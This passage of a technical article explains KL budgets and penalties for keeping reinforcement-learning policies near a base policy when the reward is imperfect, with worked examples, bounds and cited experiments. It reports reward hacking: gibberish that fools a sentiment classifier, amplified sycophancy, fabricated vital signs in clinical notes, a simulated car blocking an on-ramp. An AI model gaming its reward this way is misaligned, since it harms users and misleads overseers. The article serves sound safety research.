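# Limiting how far reinforcement learning may move from a base policy when the reward is imperfect

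## What a KL budget is and what it is meant to prevent

A KL budget is a limit on how far reinforcement learning may move an agent's behaviour from a starting behaviour that its designers already find acceptable. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory of how much two probability distributions differ. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and shifts toward whatever earned more. Designers cannot write down everything they want from a car or a chatbot, so they nearly always reward something measurable that usually goes along with it. Pursuing that measure hard enough can ruin the other things they want. The method is best known for its use in training chat models such as ChatGPT, where it is mostly applied as a penalty rather than a strict cap.

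### A language model trained to write cheerfully

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a small OpenAI experiment that shows the problem a KL budget is meant to prevent. The team trained a language model to continue short passages from novels in a positive mood, adding 24 tokens to each (a token is a word or a piece of a word). The reward came from a classifier, trained on Amazon reviews, that estimates the probability that a text is positive. When nothing limited how far the model could move from the base model, it continued three quite different passages with the same string, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily". The classifier rated such output 99.97 per cent positive.

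The language model here is a *policy*: a rule that gives the probability of each action, in this case each next token, in each situation. The classifier's score is the *proxy reward*, the measurable quantity that training pushes up. What the team actually wanted was a cheerful continuation in readable English that fits the passage. That is the *true reward*, and no one had a formula for it. The model as it stood before this training wrote ordinary fiction, not especially cheerful but perfectly coherent, and it serves as the *base policy*, the one the trained policy should stay close to. (The literature also calls it the reference policy.)

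The gibberish is a clear case of *reward hacking*, but it is less clear whether dull prose would count. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that a definition needs a threshold and that the base policy's true reward is a natural one. They define reward hacking as raising the proxy reward in a way that makes the true reward lower than the base policy's. They apply this definition to a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars travel among human drivers. The true reward is short commutes for everyone, the proxy is average speed, and the base policy is a standard model of how people drive. Unrestrained training on average speed left the true reward below the base policy's, so it counts as hacking. A policy that merely shortened commutes less than it could have would not count.

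### Measuring the distance

The KL divergence of a new policy from the base policy is

KL(policy || base) = sum over all outputs x of policy(x) × log( policy(x) / base(x) )

KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, averaged over outputs sampled from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.

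If a policy drops half of the base policy's outputs (by probability) and doubles the probability of the rest, its KL divergence from the base policy is log 2, or 0.69 nats. Keeping only a tenth, in the same proportions, gives 2.3 nats. Always producing one particular output that the base policy produces one time in a million gives 13.8 nats.

The order of the two policies matters because the divergence averages over what the new policy does. If the new policy stops doing something that the base policy does a tenth of the time, the divergence is about 0.11 nats. If it starts doing something a tenth of the time that the base policy does once in a million, the divergence is about 1.06 nats, ten times as much. If the base policy never does something, giving it any probability makes the divergence infinite. This asymmetry makes the measure attractive for safety. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024)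 point out in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that under a tight limit, very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the base policy have to stay very unlikely, whereas a measure based on plain differences between probabilities would barely change if an outcome's probability rose from one in a million to one in a thousand.

Cohen and colleagues also give a more intuitive interpretation of the KL divergence, based on an observer who watches the actions and tries to tell which of the two policies is producing them. If it is the new policy, the KL divergence is the amount of evidence for this that the observer can expect to gather. At 3 nats, the logarithm of the observer's odds in favor of the new policy rises by 3 on average, which corresponds to a factor of about 20 in the odds.

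In a text or any other sequence of actions, the probabilities of the steps multiply and their logarithms add. The KL divergence over a whole task is therefore the expected sum of the divergences at each step. Strictly speaking, a KL budget limits that sum. Cohen and colleagues set their budget over the agent's entire life and take the worst case over everything the agent might observe.

### Penalty and budget

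There are two ways to write the safeguard down. A *KL budget* is a hard constraint: maximise the mean proxy reward, subject to KL(policy || base) being at most B nats. A *KL penalty* is a charge: maximise

mean proxy reward − beta × KL(policy || base)

with no cap at all. Here beta is a positive number that the designer picks.

Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for constrained problems, turn the budget into the penalty. The method maximises the mean proxy reward minus beta × (KL − B), where beta is the multiplier on the constraint. The term beta × B does not depend on the policy, so the policy that maximises this expression also maximises the penalised reward above. Because the mean proxy reward is linear in the policy's probabilities and the KL divergence is convex in them, every positive budget that restrains the policy has a beta for which the budgeted and penalised problems have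 the same solution. If the budget is so large that the policy with the highest proxy reward fits inside it, beta is zero. Beta is the rate at which the highest achievable mean proxy reward rises per extra nat of budget.

Each budget therefore has a corresponding beta, and anyone who knew the whole reward function in advance could use either. The choice matters because nobody does. With a fixed beta, the penalty per unit of KL divergence stays constant and the reward determines how far the policy moves, so a policy that finds outputs with enormous proxy scores will move a long way to produce them. Beta also depends on the units of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta. A budget sets the distance directly and lets beta adjust.

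Ziegler and colleagues ran into a milder form of this problem. Training runs with the same beta but different random seeds ended up at quite different distances from the base policy, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, the team therefore adjusted beta by at most 2 per cent per update, raising it when the measured divergence was above a target and lowering it when the divergence was below. The targets were 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 nats for vividly descriptive text, or roughly 0.4 and 0.25 nats per token. This is not quite a budget, because the controller also moves the policy further from the base when the divergence is below the target.

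### The best policy under a penalty

For a one-step task, the best policy under a KL penalty has an exact formula. A language model's complete answer can count as a single action, so generating it can be a one-step task.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives it with a Lagrange multiplier, lambda, which keeps the probabilities summing to one. Differentiating the penalised reward with respect to the probability of a single output x, and setting the result to zero, gives

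proxy(x) − beta × [ log( policy(x) / base(x) ) + 1 ] + lambda = 0

Neither beta nor lambda depends on x. The logarithm of the probability ratio must therefore equal proxy(x)/beta plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives

policy(x) = base(x) × exp( proxy(x) / beta ) / Z

where Z is the sum of base(x) × exp(proxy(x)/beta) over all outputs, the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. This operation is called *exponential tilting*.

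Proving that the tilted policy is the best one takes more than setting a derivative to zero. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in the appendix to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the penalised reward of any policy equals beta × log Z minus beta times that policy's KL divergence from the tilted policy. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the tilted policy is the unique maximum.

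Under this formula, two outputs with the same proxy reward keep the relative odds they had under the base policy, which is why a lightly tilted language model still sounds like the original. If one output scores d higher than another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by exp(d/beta). An output with base probability zero stays at zero. This rules out almost nothing for real language models because, as Zhao notes, they give almost every sequence some probability, however small. A very large beta leaves the base policy almost unchanged, and as beta shrinks toward zero, probability concentrates on the outputs with the highest proxy reward. Because the formula doesn't include the true reward, a good answer and a worthless one with the same proxy score have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor.

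The formula describes the policy that training approaches, but training may stop before reaching it. For the cheerful-text task, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the tilted policy directly by drawing many continuations from the base policy and reweighting them. After two million training continuations, their trained policies had much lower proxy reward than the tilted policy at the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap.

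### A worked example

Suppose a model can give three kinds of answer. Ordinary answers have base probability 0.899 and score 0 on both the proxy reward and the true reward. Good answers have base probability 0.1 and score 1 on both. Exploits, which are answers the proxy wrongly rewards, have base probability 0.001 and score 3 on the proxy but −10 on the true reward. The numbers are invented, but exploits are usually rare, highly rewarded by the proxy, and bad.

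With beta at 1, the tilt multiplies the base probability of ordinary answers by exp(0) = 1, good answers by exp(1) = 2.72 and exploits by exp(3) = 20.1. The products, 0.899, 0.272 and 0.0201, sum to Z = 1.191, and dividing them by Z gives the new probabilities of 0.755, 0.228 and 0.0169. The mean true reward is then 0.2283 × 1 − 0.01687 × 10 = 0.060. The KL divergence of a tilted policy is the mean proxy reward divided by beta, minus log Z, which here is 0.279 − 0.175 = 0.104 nats. The other rows of the table are calculated the same way.

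| Policy | Ordinary answers (proxy 0, true 0) | Good answers (proxy 1, true 1) | Exploits (proxy 3, true −10) | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.103 | 0.090 | 0 |
| beta = 2 | 0.841 | 0.154 | 0.0042 | 0.167 | 0.112 | 0.017 |
| beta = 1 | 0.755 | 0.228 | 0.0169 | 0.279 | 0.060 | 0.10 |
| beta = 0.5 | 0.440 | 0.362 | 0.198 | 0.955 | −1.61 | 1.2 |

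The proxy reward rises with each row of the table. The true reward rises a little and then collapses, because the tilt multiplies exploits faster than good answers. It peaks at just under 0.113, with a beta of about 1.9 and a distance of 0.020 nats. Beyond that point the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls, which is called *overoptimisation*. At about 0.07 nats the true reward drops below the base policy's 0.090, and the policy is hacking its reward in the sense defined above. Exploits still make up only 1.2 per cent of its answers at that distance, so someone who read a few dozen samples could easily miss them.

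The distances in this example are small, but their size doesn't generalize. A safe budget depends on how rare the exploits are under the base policy, how much the proxy overrates them and how much harm they do. The example does show a general risk, which is that a budget can be too large to have any effect. A policy that produced only exploits would be log 1000, or 6.9 nats, from the base policy, so a budget above that would not prevent even this.

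Lowering beta from 2 to 1 raises the mean proxy reward by 0.112 and the KL divergence by 0.087 nats. The gain is about 1.3 units of reward per nat, which lies between the two values of beta, as it should, because beta is the minimum reward gain that justifies an additional nat.

The example also shows how a penalty and a budget differ when exploits score higher than the designer expected. Suppose they score 6 on the proxy instead of 3. A designer who fixed beta at 2 now gets a policy 0.051 nats from the base policy, with a mean true reward of −0.033. A designer who fixed a budget of 0.017 nats gets an effective beta of about 2.8 and a mean true reward of 0.054. Both do worse than the base policy, but the loss is smaller with the budget.

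### Where the method came from

The idea came into language modelling from KL control, a branch of optimal control in which agents seek reward but are penalised for deviating from a prior policy. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to generating melodies and molecules. The base policy for music was a small neural network trained on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Its melodies were dull, and 63 per cent of its notes fell in stretches of excessive repetition. The reward consisted of rules from a composition textbook, which the team described as an incomplete measure of good music. They kept the new policy near the base policy because the songs contained most of what makes a melody pleasant and the rules only a fraction of it. The KL-controlled versions almost eliminated excessive repetition, and listeners clearly preferred their melodies to those of the original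 network. A network trained on the rules alone drifted so far that the probabilities the base policy gave its notes were close to those for random notes.

The molecule experiment went less well. The model could exploit the reward by writing a single nitrogen atom over and over, or long chains of carbon, which scored unrealistically well on a measure of how a compound dissolves. The team added penalties by hand against these outputs. Even then, the tuned model favoured simple, carbon-heavy molecules, and its score on an overall index of resemblance to drugs dropped from 0.678 to 0.417. One reason Jaques and colleagues offer is that carbon was already very likely under the base policy. A KL penalty discourages behaviour that is rare under the base policy, so it gives little protection against faults that are already common under it.

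Ziegler and colleagues replaced hand-written rules with human judgement. People picked the best of four continuations, a second network (the reward model) learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning raised that network's score minus the KL penalty. With 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the result to the base policy's text 88 per cent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 per cent for description. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method on a larger scale to summaries of Reddit posts, with a base policy already trained on human-written summaries. They also varied beta to see how far they could optimise against the reward model. Human judges found that light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, quality fell, as in the worked example, and eventually the reward model tended to give higher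 scores to the summaries people liked less.

These papers give more than one reason for the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues say it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. Korbak and colleagues stress the collapse, because maximising reward alone puts all probability on the single highest-scoring text. They argue that this would be a defect in a language model even if the reward were perfect. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) take the main purpose to be limiting the damage from errors in the reward model.

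A 2019 experiment by Ziegler and colleagues suggests that the KL penalty prevents gibberish by keeping text close to ordinary language, rather than just by keeping it varied. When they replaced the penalty with a bonus for variety, the output was a little more varied but still gibberish, with the same near-perfect score.

A KL penalty can keep a policy within the range of what its base policy might write, but that range may include very bad text. The same team discovered this when a change to their code flipped the sign of the reward while training still kept the policy near natural language. Human raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model, now rewarded for low marks, learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text even from innocent openings. The team was asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

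Korbak and colleagues later interpreted the penalty as Bayesian inference, without reference to reward maximisation. Bayes' rule updates a prior distribution by multiplying it by the strength of the evidence and renormalising. Exponential tilting is the same operation, with the base policy as the prior and exp(proxy/beta) as the evidence. If the proxy reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then at beta = 1 the tilted policy is exactly the base policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A larger beta gives the same evidence less weight. This interpretation separates having the wrong target distribution from failing to reach the right one, and a better training algorithm helps only with reaching the target. If the proxy is wrong, the evidence is wrong, and so is the target distribution. In the table, at beta = 1, the evidence favours each exploit over an ordinary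 answer by twenty to one. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view gives limited guidance on choosing settings such as beta.

### Limits on each step of training

Reinforcement learning also uses KL divergence for another purpose that is easy to confuse with this one. Many training algorithms work in rounds. In each round, the current policy collects experience, and the algorithm uses that experience to estimate which actions did better than average and update the policy accordingly. Those estimates are reliable only for policies similar to the one that collected the data, so the algorithm limits how far a single update may go, often by capping or penalising the KL divergence between the new policy and the previous one. This limit is called a *trust region*. Kwa and colleagues explain that it guards against unreliable estimates of how good an action is, while the KL penalty on a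 language model guards against a reward that is itself wrong.

A trust region moves with the policy, so it does not bound the total distance from the base policy. In the three-answer example, if each round applies a heavy penalty, beta = 10, but measures the divergence from the previous round's policy instead of the base policy, every round multiplies the current probabilities by exp(proxy/10) and renormalises. After twenty rounds the factors combine into exp(2 × proxy), the same as a single tilt from the base policy at beta = 0.5. No round moves the policy by more than about 0.006 nats, yet it ends 1.2 nats from the base policy with a mean true reward of −1.61. Further rounds move it closer to producing only exploits.

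Jaques and colleagues make the same distinction when discussing earlier work. A method that uses the previous round's policy as its prior still solves the original problem of maximising reward, only more cautiously, whereas theirs uses a frozen copy of the base policy throughout. The two approaches can be combined. Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues both trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which restrains the size of each update, and added the penalty for distance from the base policy to the reward.

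## Checking that the proxy reward tracks the true one under the base policy

In the three-answer example, a mild tilt raised the mean true reward from 0.090 to almost 0.113 before stronger tilts ruined it. A KL budget is useful only if a mild tilt raises the true reward in this way. Otherwise the best budget is zero, which means using the base policy. Whether a mild tilt helps depends on how the proxy reward and the true reward vary together among the outputs the base policy already produces.

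### Why a small move helps

Let t stand for 1/beta, so that a larger t means more pressure on the proxy reward. The tilted policy gives each output x the probability base(x) × exp(t × proxy(x)) / Z. If t rises slightly, the logarithm of that probability changes at a rate equal to proxy(x) minus the policy's mean proxy reward. Outputs that score above the current average gain probability and the rest lose it. Weighting each change in probability by the output's true reward and adding up gives

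rate of change of mean true reward = sum over x of policy(x) × true(x) × ( proxy(x) − mean proxy reward )

The right-hand side is the *covariance* of the two rewards under the current policy. It is positive when outputs with above-average proxy reward tend to have above-average true reward. Dividing it by the standard deviations of both rewards gives their *correlation*, which has the same sign and lies between −1 and 1.

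At t = 0 the current policy is the base policy. A positive correlation under the base policy therefore guarantees that a small enough tilt raises the true reward in a one-step task, whatever else is wrong with the proxy. The improvement lasts until the covariance, recalculated under the tilted policy, reaches zero. If the correlation starts out negative, the first move already does harm. (The derivation needs Z to be finite, which can fail under heavy-tailed error, where extreme errors are rarer than ordinary ones but not exponentially rare.)

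In the three-answer example, the covariance under the base policy is 0.061 and the correlation is 0.44. The covariance falls to 0.010 at beta = 2, reaches zero at a beta of about 1.86, where the true reward peaks, and is −0.29 at beta = 1. Exploits make up less than half a per cent of answers at the peak, but each one has a large effect on the covariance because both of its rewards are far from the average. For the same reason, if exploits made up 0.31 per cent of the base policy's answers instead of 0.1 per cent, the starting correlation would be zero and no tilt would raise the true reward.

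For a tilt of any size, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that the change in the mean of any quantity exactly equals its covariance with exp(proxy/beta) under the base policy, divided by Z. At beta = 1 in the example, this gives −0.036 / 1.19 = −0.030, the fall from 0.090 to 0.060 in the table. The proxy scores an exploit three times as high as a good answer, but exp(proxy) is 20.1 for the exploit and 2.7 for the good answer. The true reward can therefore correlate positively with the proxy but negatively with its exponential on the same base-policy outputs.

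The gain also has a price in nats. As *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) and *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) both derive, the KL divergence from the base policy grows with t at a rate of t times the variance of the proxy reward under the current policy. For small t, the divergence is therefore about t² × variance / 2, while the gain in true reward is about t × covariance. Eliminating t gives

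gain in true reward ≈ correlation × standard deviation of true reward × √(2 × KL)

Quadrupling a small budget therefore only doubles the gain. If the two rewards have a joint normal distribution under the base policy, the formula is exact at every distance and the true reward never starts to fall, because tilting shifts such a distribution without changing its covariance. Overoptimisation occurs only if the two rewards are related differently among high-scoring outputs than among typical ones.

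A chatbot doesn't choose its prompts, so training can only shift probability between answers to the same prompt. The covariance that matters is therefore the one within each prompt, averaged over prompts. A correlation calculated over all answers pooled across prompts can be badly misleading. Suppose a chatbot gets an easy question and a hard one, each with two equally likely answers. On the easy question, the answers score 10 and 9 on the proxy reward but 9 and 10 on the true reward. On the hard question, they score 2 and 1 on the proxy but 1 and 2 on the true reward. The pooled correlation is 0.97, because both rewards are higher for the easy question. But on each question, the answer with the higher proxy reward has the lower true reward, so every tilt toward the proxy lowers the true reward.

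### What counts as a proxy

Earlier work used a much stricter condition than correlation. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) called a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They showed that, when policies may choose at random among actions, two rewards that rank policies differently can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, which makes it useless for training.

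The condition is this strict because expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and a proxy scores them 0, 1 and 2, which ranks them correctly. A policy that gives the first answer 52 per cent of the time and the third 48 per cent has a mean proxy reward of 0.96 and a mean true reward of 1.44. Switching to the second answer every time raises the proxy reward to 1 but lowers the true reward to 1. Skalse and colleagues found useful unhackable pairs when they allowed only deterministic policies or a finite set of policies, but a KL penalty doesn't restrict training in either way.

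Laidlaw and colleagues replace this condition with one about the base policy. They define an *r-correlated proxy* as a reward that has a correlation r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. In a one-step task with a single prompt, this is the correlation over the base policy's outputs. The proxy is *hackable* if maximising it can result in reward hacking. The proxy in the three-answer example is 0.44-correlated, and it is hackable because maximising it produces only exploits.

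Their definition has two advantages. It excludes rewards that nobody would call a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign flipped. Training on the flipped reward would make things worse, but it wouldn't be reward hacking because that reward was never a good measure. The definition also lets the proxy and true rewards disagree by any amount about behaviour that the base policy rarely or never shows. In their traffic simulator, the policy trained on average speed learned to park a car on the on-ramp, so that the motorway flowed freely while everyone behind the car waited. Human drivers rarely do this, so it has almost no effect on the correlation between speed and commute time in ordinary traffic.

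### A lower bound on the true reward

A derivative at the starting point doesn't reveal how far the policy may go. For that, Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that uses a different measure of distance, the *chi-squared divergence*:

chi-squared(policy || base) = sum over x of ( policy(x) − base(x) )² / base(x)

Chi-squared divergence equals the average probability ratio, policy(x)/base(x), over the new policy's outputs, minus one. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so large ratios raise chi-squared far more than they raise KL. If the new policy drops half of the base policy's outputs, measured by probability, and doubles the probability of the rest, chi-squared is 1 and KL is 0.69 nats. If it always produces an output that the base policy produces one time in a million, chi-squared is 999,999 but KL is only 13.8 nats.

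In a one-step task, the theorem is

true gain / sd(true) ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain / sd(proxy) − √( (1 − r²) × chi-squared ) ]

where the gains are relative to the base policy and sd is the standard deviation under the base policy. The version for tasks with many steps compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action.

We can prove this by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, then subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for, and it has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can shift the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times the square root of chi-squared. So the remainder can contribute at most √((1 − r²) × chi-squared) to the proxy gain, and the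 rest has to come from the true reward.

Suppose r is 0.8, so √(1 − r²) is 0.6, and training has raised the proxy reward by one standard deviation. If the policy's chi-squared divergence from the base policy is 1, the true reward has risen by at least (1 − 0.6 × √1)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If the divergence is 4, the bound is (1 − 0.6 × √4)/0.8 = −0.25, and the true reward may have fallen. The bound is zero at a divergence of about 2.8, and beyond that it no longer guarantees any improvement.

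In the three-answer example, the bound is close to the actual change in true reward. At beta = 2, where the chi-squared divergence is 0.043, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.017, and the actual gain is 0.022. At beta = 1, where the divergence is 0.44, the bound is −0.034, and the actual change is −0.030.

The theorem also suggests how strong the penalty should be. Maximising the bound is the same as maximising the proxy reward minus a penalty of sd(proxy) × √(1 − r²) × √(chi-squared). The coefficient on √(chi-squared) is therefore 0.6 standard deviations of the proxy reward when the correlation r is 0.8, and 0.9 when r is 0.44.

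The guarantee depends on knowing the correlation r, and overestimating it can make a negative bound look positive. For a proxy gain of one standard deviation at a chi-squared divergence of 2, a correlation of 0.8 gives a bound of +0.19. If the real correlation is 0.4, the bound is −0.74. A KL budget does not automatically provide the guarantee either, because a policy can have a small KL divergence and a large chi-squared divergence.

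Even when r is known, the bound may not be positive for any policy. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct one task in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound is never positive, and another in which maximising the bound leads to the best possible policy. With a single prompt, a slight tilt always makes the bound positive. The tasks where it is never positive have several starting situations, and the proxy reward differs between them in ways that the policy can't influence. Those differences add to the proxy's standard deviation, so any gain the policy can achieve counts for less in the bound. Maximising the bound in such a task still prevents hacking, but it may do so by leaving the base policy unchanged.

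Many different true rewards can have the same correlation with a given proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) presents a training method based on this fact. Among the reward functions whose correlation with the proxy is r, an adversary picks the one on which the policy scores lowest, and the policy is trained to maximise that reward. In experiments on five simulated tasks, this method improved the worst-case reward.

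### Goldilocks' law

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies what happens when there is no limit on how far the agent may move from a base policy. In its model, a very capable agent knows which outcomes each of its policies would produce and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer can give the agent only a limited number of bits of information about what people want.

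They compare the result with two reference points. The first is the best that a policy can do without any information about the world or human preferences. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over, which is useless but harmless. The second is what happens when a highly capable agent rearranges the world to maximise a reward unrelated to human preferences. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the two.

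Their first theorem gives the least information a proxy must carry about the true reward if maximising it is to be safe:

bits needed ≥ (1 / attainability) × KL( threshold || value of maximising an unrelated reward )

The KL term measures the divergence between two coin flips whose chances of heads are the two values, with half a standard deviation added to the second. Each outcome has some probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. Attainability is the highest of these probabilities. A low attainability multiplies the information needed because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to pick out a safe one in each of many possible cases.

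The size of the bound depends on the inputs. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.001 for the unrelated reward and an attainability of one in a million, the KL term is about 4 bits. The bound is then 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a large set of human judgements could plausibly supply. Marklund and colleagues consider a much more demanding case, a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software, where one outcome is the record of everything the agent will observe. They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

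They prove what they call Goldilocks' law. The agent starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies, and a KL penalty keeps it near that starting point. If some of these policies sometimes turn out better than others, then for any number of bits, however small, there is a proxy carrying at most that many bits and a penalty strength at which the agent does better on average than the starting point. Without the penalty, the same proxy could lead to catastrophe.

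The proof again uses the covariance between the proxy and the true reward. The proxy is a small multiple of the true reward plus independent random noise. The noise adds nothing to the covariance on average, so the covariance is that small multiple times the variance of the true reward, which is positive.

This result shows only that a suitable proxy exists. The proof constructs one from the true reward, which no designer can do. It does not show how to tell whether a particular reward model is suitable, which beta to use or how large the gain will be. With a very small multiple, the gain may be negligible, and an unlucky draw of the noise can make the covariance negative.

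Real proxy errors are also not independent of the true reward. In the three-answer example, the proxy overrates exploits, the worst answers, by 13. A small tilt toward the proxy still helps, because it only requires the proxy to have positive covariance with the true reward. If we write the proxy as the true reward plus an error, this covariance is the variance of the true reward plus the covariance between the error and the true reward. In the example, that is 0.192 − 0.131 = 0.061. When the second term is negative, the first move is beneficial as long as that term is smaller in magnitude than the variance.

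The catastrophe theorem depends more heavily on independence. It treats the values of different outcomes as independent draws from the same distribution, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In a second theorem they allow known clusters of outcomes that share a value, with values independent across clusters. They argue that the bound stays about as large if the outcomes in a cluster tend to become attainable or unattainable together. Their argument is hard to apply to a cluster such as "the grid keeps running much as it does today", because a capable agent could nearly always bring that about and it is much more likely to be acceptable than a cluster drawn at random.

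Both theorems about the information needed also assume that human preferences are independent of the set of outcomes the agent could bring about. In a later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) explain why the course the world would take without an agent usually carries information about preferences. People have shaped the world to suit themselves and still do, and evolution has fitted people to their surroundings, which is why they both need oxygen and have it. The assumption could still hold, because it concerns the whole set of attainable outcomes, not which action leads to which outcome. An agent that could turn the present world into almost anything might face a set that reveals little about human preferences. But the assumption looks wrong for a weaker agent, whose attainable outcomes all resemble the present. Ordinary behaviour likewise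 contains information about preferences that the proxy then doesn't have to supply, which helps explain why staying near a sensible base policy works.

### Estimating the correlation

To estimate the correlation, a designer can sample outputs from the base policy, ask experts to score them for true reward, and compare the scores with the proxy's. If there are many prompts, the designer needs at least two outputs for each to compare answers to the same prompt. For a learned reward model, the designer can also use the error on such a sample, because Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the mean squared error under the base policy is at most a fraction e of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 1 − e.

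Such a sample contains very little information about rare outputs. In the three-answer example, a hundred answers from the base policy have a 90 per cent chance of including no exploit. The two rewards then agree on every answer in the sample, and the estimated correlation is 1.00. If the sample includes one exploit and ten good answers, the estimate is −0.46. Neither estimate is near the real value of 0.44, and the more likely one makes the proxy look more accurate than it is. About 3,000 labels are needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one exploit.

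Labels on answers from a tilted policy are more informative. Whether further training helps depends on the covariance under the current policy, which produces more of whatever the proxy overrates. At beta = 1, exploits make up 1.7 per cent of answers, so a hundred labels have an 82 per cent chance of catching at least one. The designer can use this policy only to generate answers for labelling, without deploying it.

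Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, turn this idea into a method called *envelope sampling*. They assume that experts can label only a few outputs, and that the designer uses those labels to correct the proxy before training the final policy from the base policy. They prove that the loss from using the corrected proxy is at most a constant times the product of two factors. The first is the proxy's remaining error on the labelled distribution. The second is the largest ratio of the probability an optimised policy might give an output to the probability of sampling that output for labelling. This ratio can be enormous when the outputs to be labelled are sampled from the base policy.

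The envelope distribution minimises the worst case of that ratio. Each output's probability is proportional to the highest probability it would have after optimisation for any plausible reward, meaning any within a set distance of the current proxy. In practice, the designer trains a policy on the uncorrected proxy, samples outputs from it, and accepts each with a probability that is higher if the trained policy rarely produces it.

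In a simplified model, K different bad outputs together have probability e under the base policy, and each label corrects only the output it belongs to. Envelope sampling then needs on the order of K log K labels, and no other way of choosing outputs can do substantially better. Sampling from the base policy takes about 1/e times as many labels.

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this on a language model that answers trivia questions after the user has suggested a wrong answer. Before tilting, the model was wrong 3.1 per cent of the time. The proxy was the same model, prompted to reward agreement with the user. Tilting toward it raised the error rate to 37.7 per cent. Correcting the proxy with 256 labels on base-policy answers lowered the error rate only to about 33 per cent, because 97 per cent of those labels were on correct answers. With 256 envelope labels, the error rate was 2.1 per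 cent.

Their other experiment is closer to practical use. A model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and the proxy rewarded completeness, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs such as blood pressure readings. Another model revised the proxy's scoring instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. When those notes came from the base policy, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6 to 19.8 per cent during training, and overall quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they came from the envelope, the share after training was 1.0 per cent and quality was 0.658. Quality barely improved over the untrained model, so the main benefit was avoiding this damage. A stronger language model, rather than physicians, supplied the "true" scores, so any faults it shares with the proxy would go unnoticed.

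Most of the advantage seems to come from labelling the kinds of outputs that optimisation favours, rather than from the exact envelope formula. In a comparison on clinical notes after 64 training updates, 29 of 192 notes had severe fabrications when the labelled outputs came from the base policy, 4 when they came from the envelope, and 1 when they came from the policy trained on the uncorrected proxy. The envelope's preference for rarer outputs matters more when a proxy has several flaws of different sizes. In a simulation with four bad outputs that the proxy overrated by different amounts, the policy trained on the uncorrected proxy mostly produced the most overrated one. Labelling that policy's outputs fixed this flaw but left the other three to be exploited in the next round of training, while envelope sampling found all four.

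## Checking whether the reward can make extreme errors

Labelling can reveal which outputs a proxy overrates, but some errors may be too extreme for a KL budget to contain. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of a probability ratio, so a policy can make a very rare output much more common while adding little to the divergence. If the proxy's errors grow faster than the logarithm of their rarity, a policy can get an enormous proxy reward while remaining almost identical to the base policy. Kwa and colleagues proved this in 2024 and named it *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

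### Light and heavy tails

The proxy reward of an output is its true reward plus an error X. The upper tail of X is P(X > t), the probability that an output from the base policy has an error above t. The tail is *heavy* if it shrinks more slowly than every exponential, meaning that exp(a × t) × P(X > t) grows without limit as t increases, for every positive a. Otherwise the tail is *light*.

Normal and exponential distributions have light tails. An exponential error with mean 1 exceeds 10 about once in 22,000 outputs and 20 about once in 485 million. Power laws have heavy tails. If the probability that the error exceeds t is 1/t², it exceeds 10 once in 100 outputs and 20 once in 400.

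### Large rewards for almost no divergence

For the power-law error, P(X > t) = 1/t² for every t above 1. Given a high threshold t and a number c, we can construct a new policy that gives a total probability of c/t to the outputs whose error exceeds t. It multiplies the probabilities of these outputs by the same factor and scales all other probabilities down slightly so that the total remains 1. The favoured outputs all have errors above t, so the mean error rises by at least about (c/t) × t = c.

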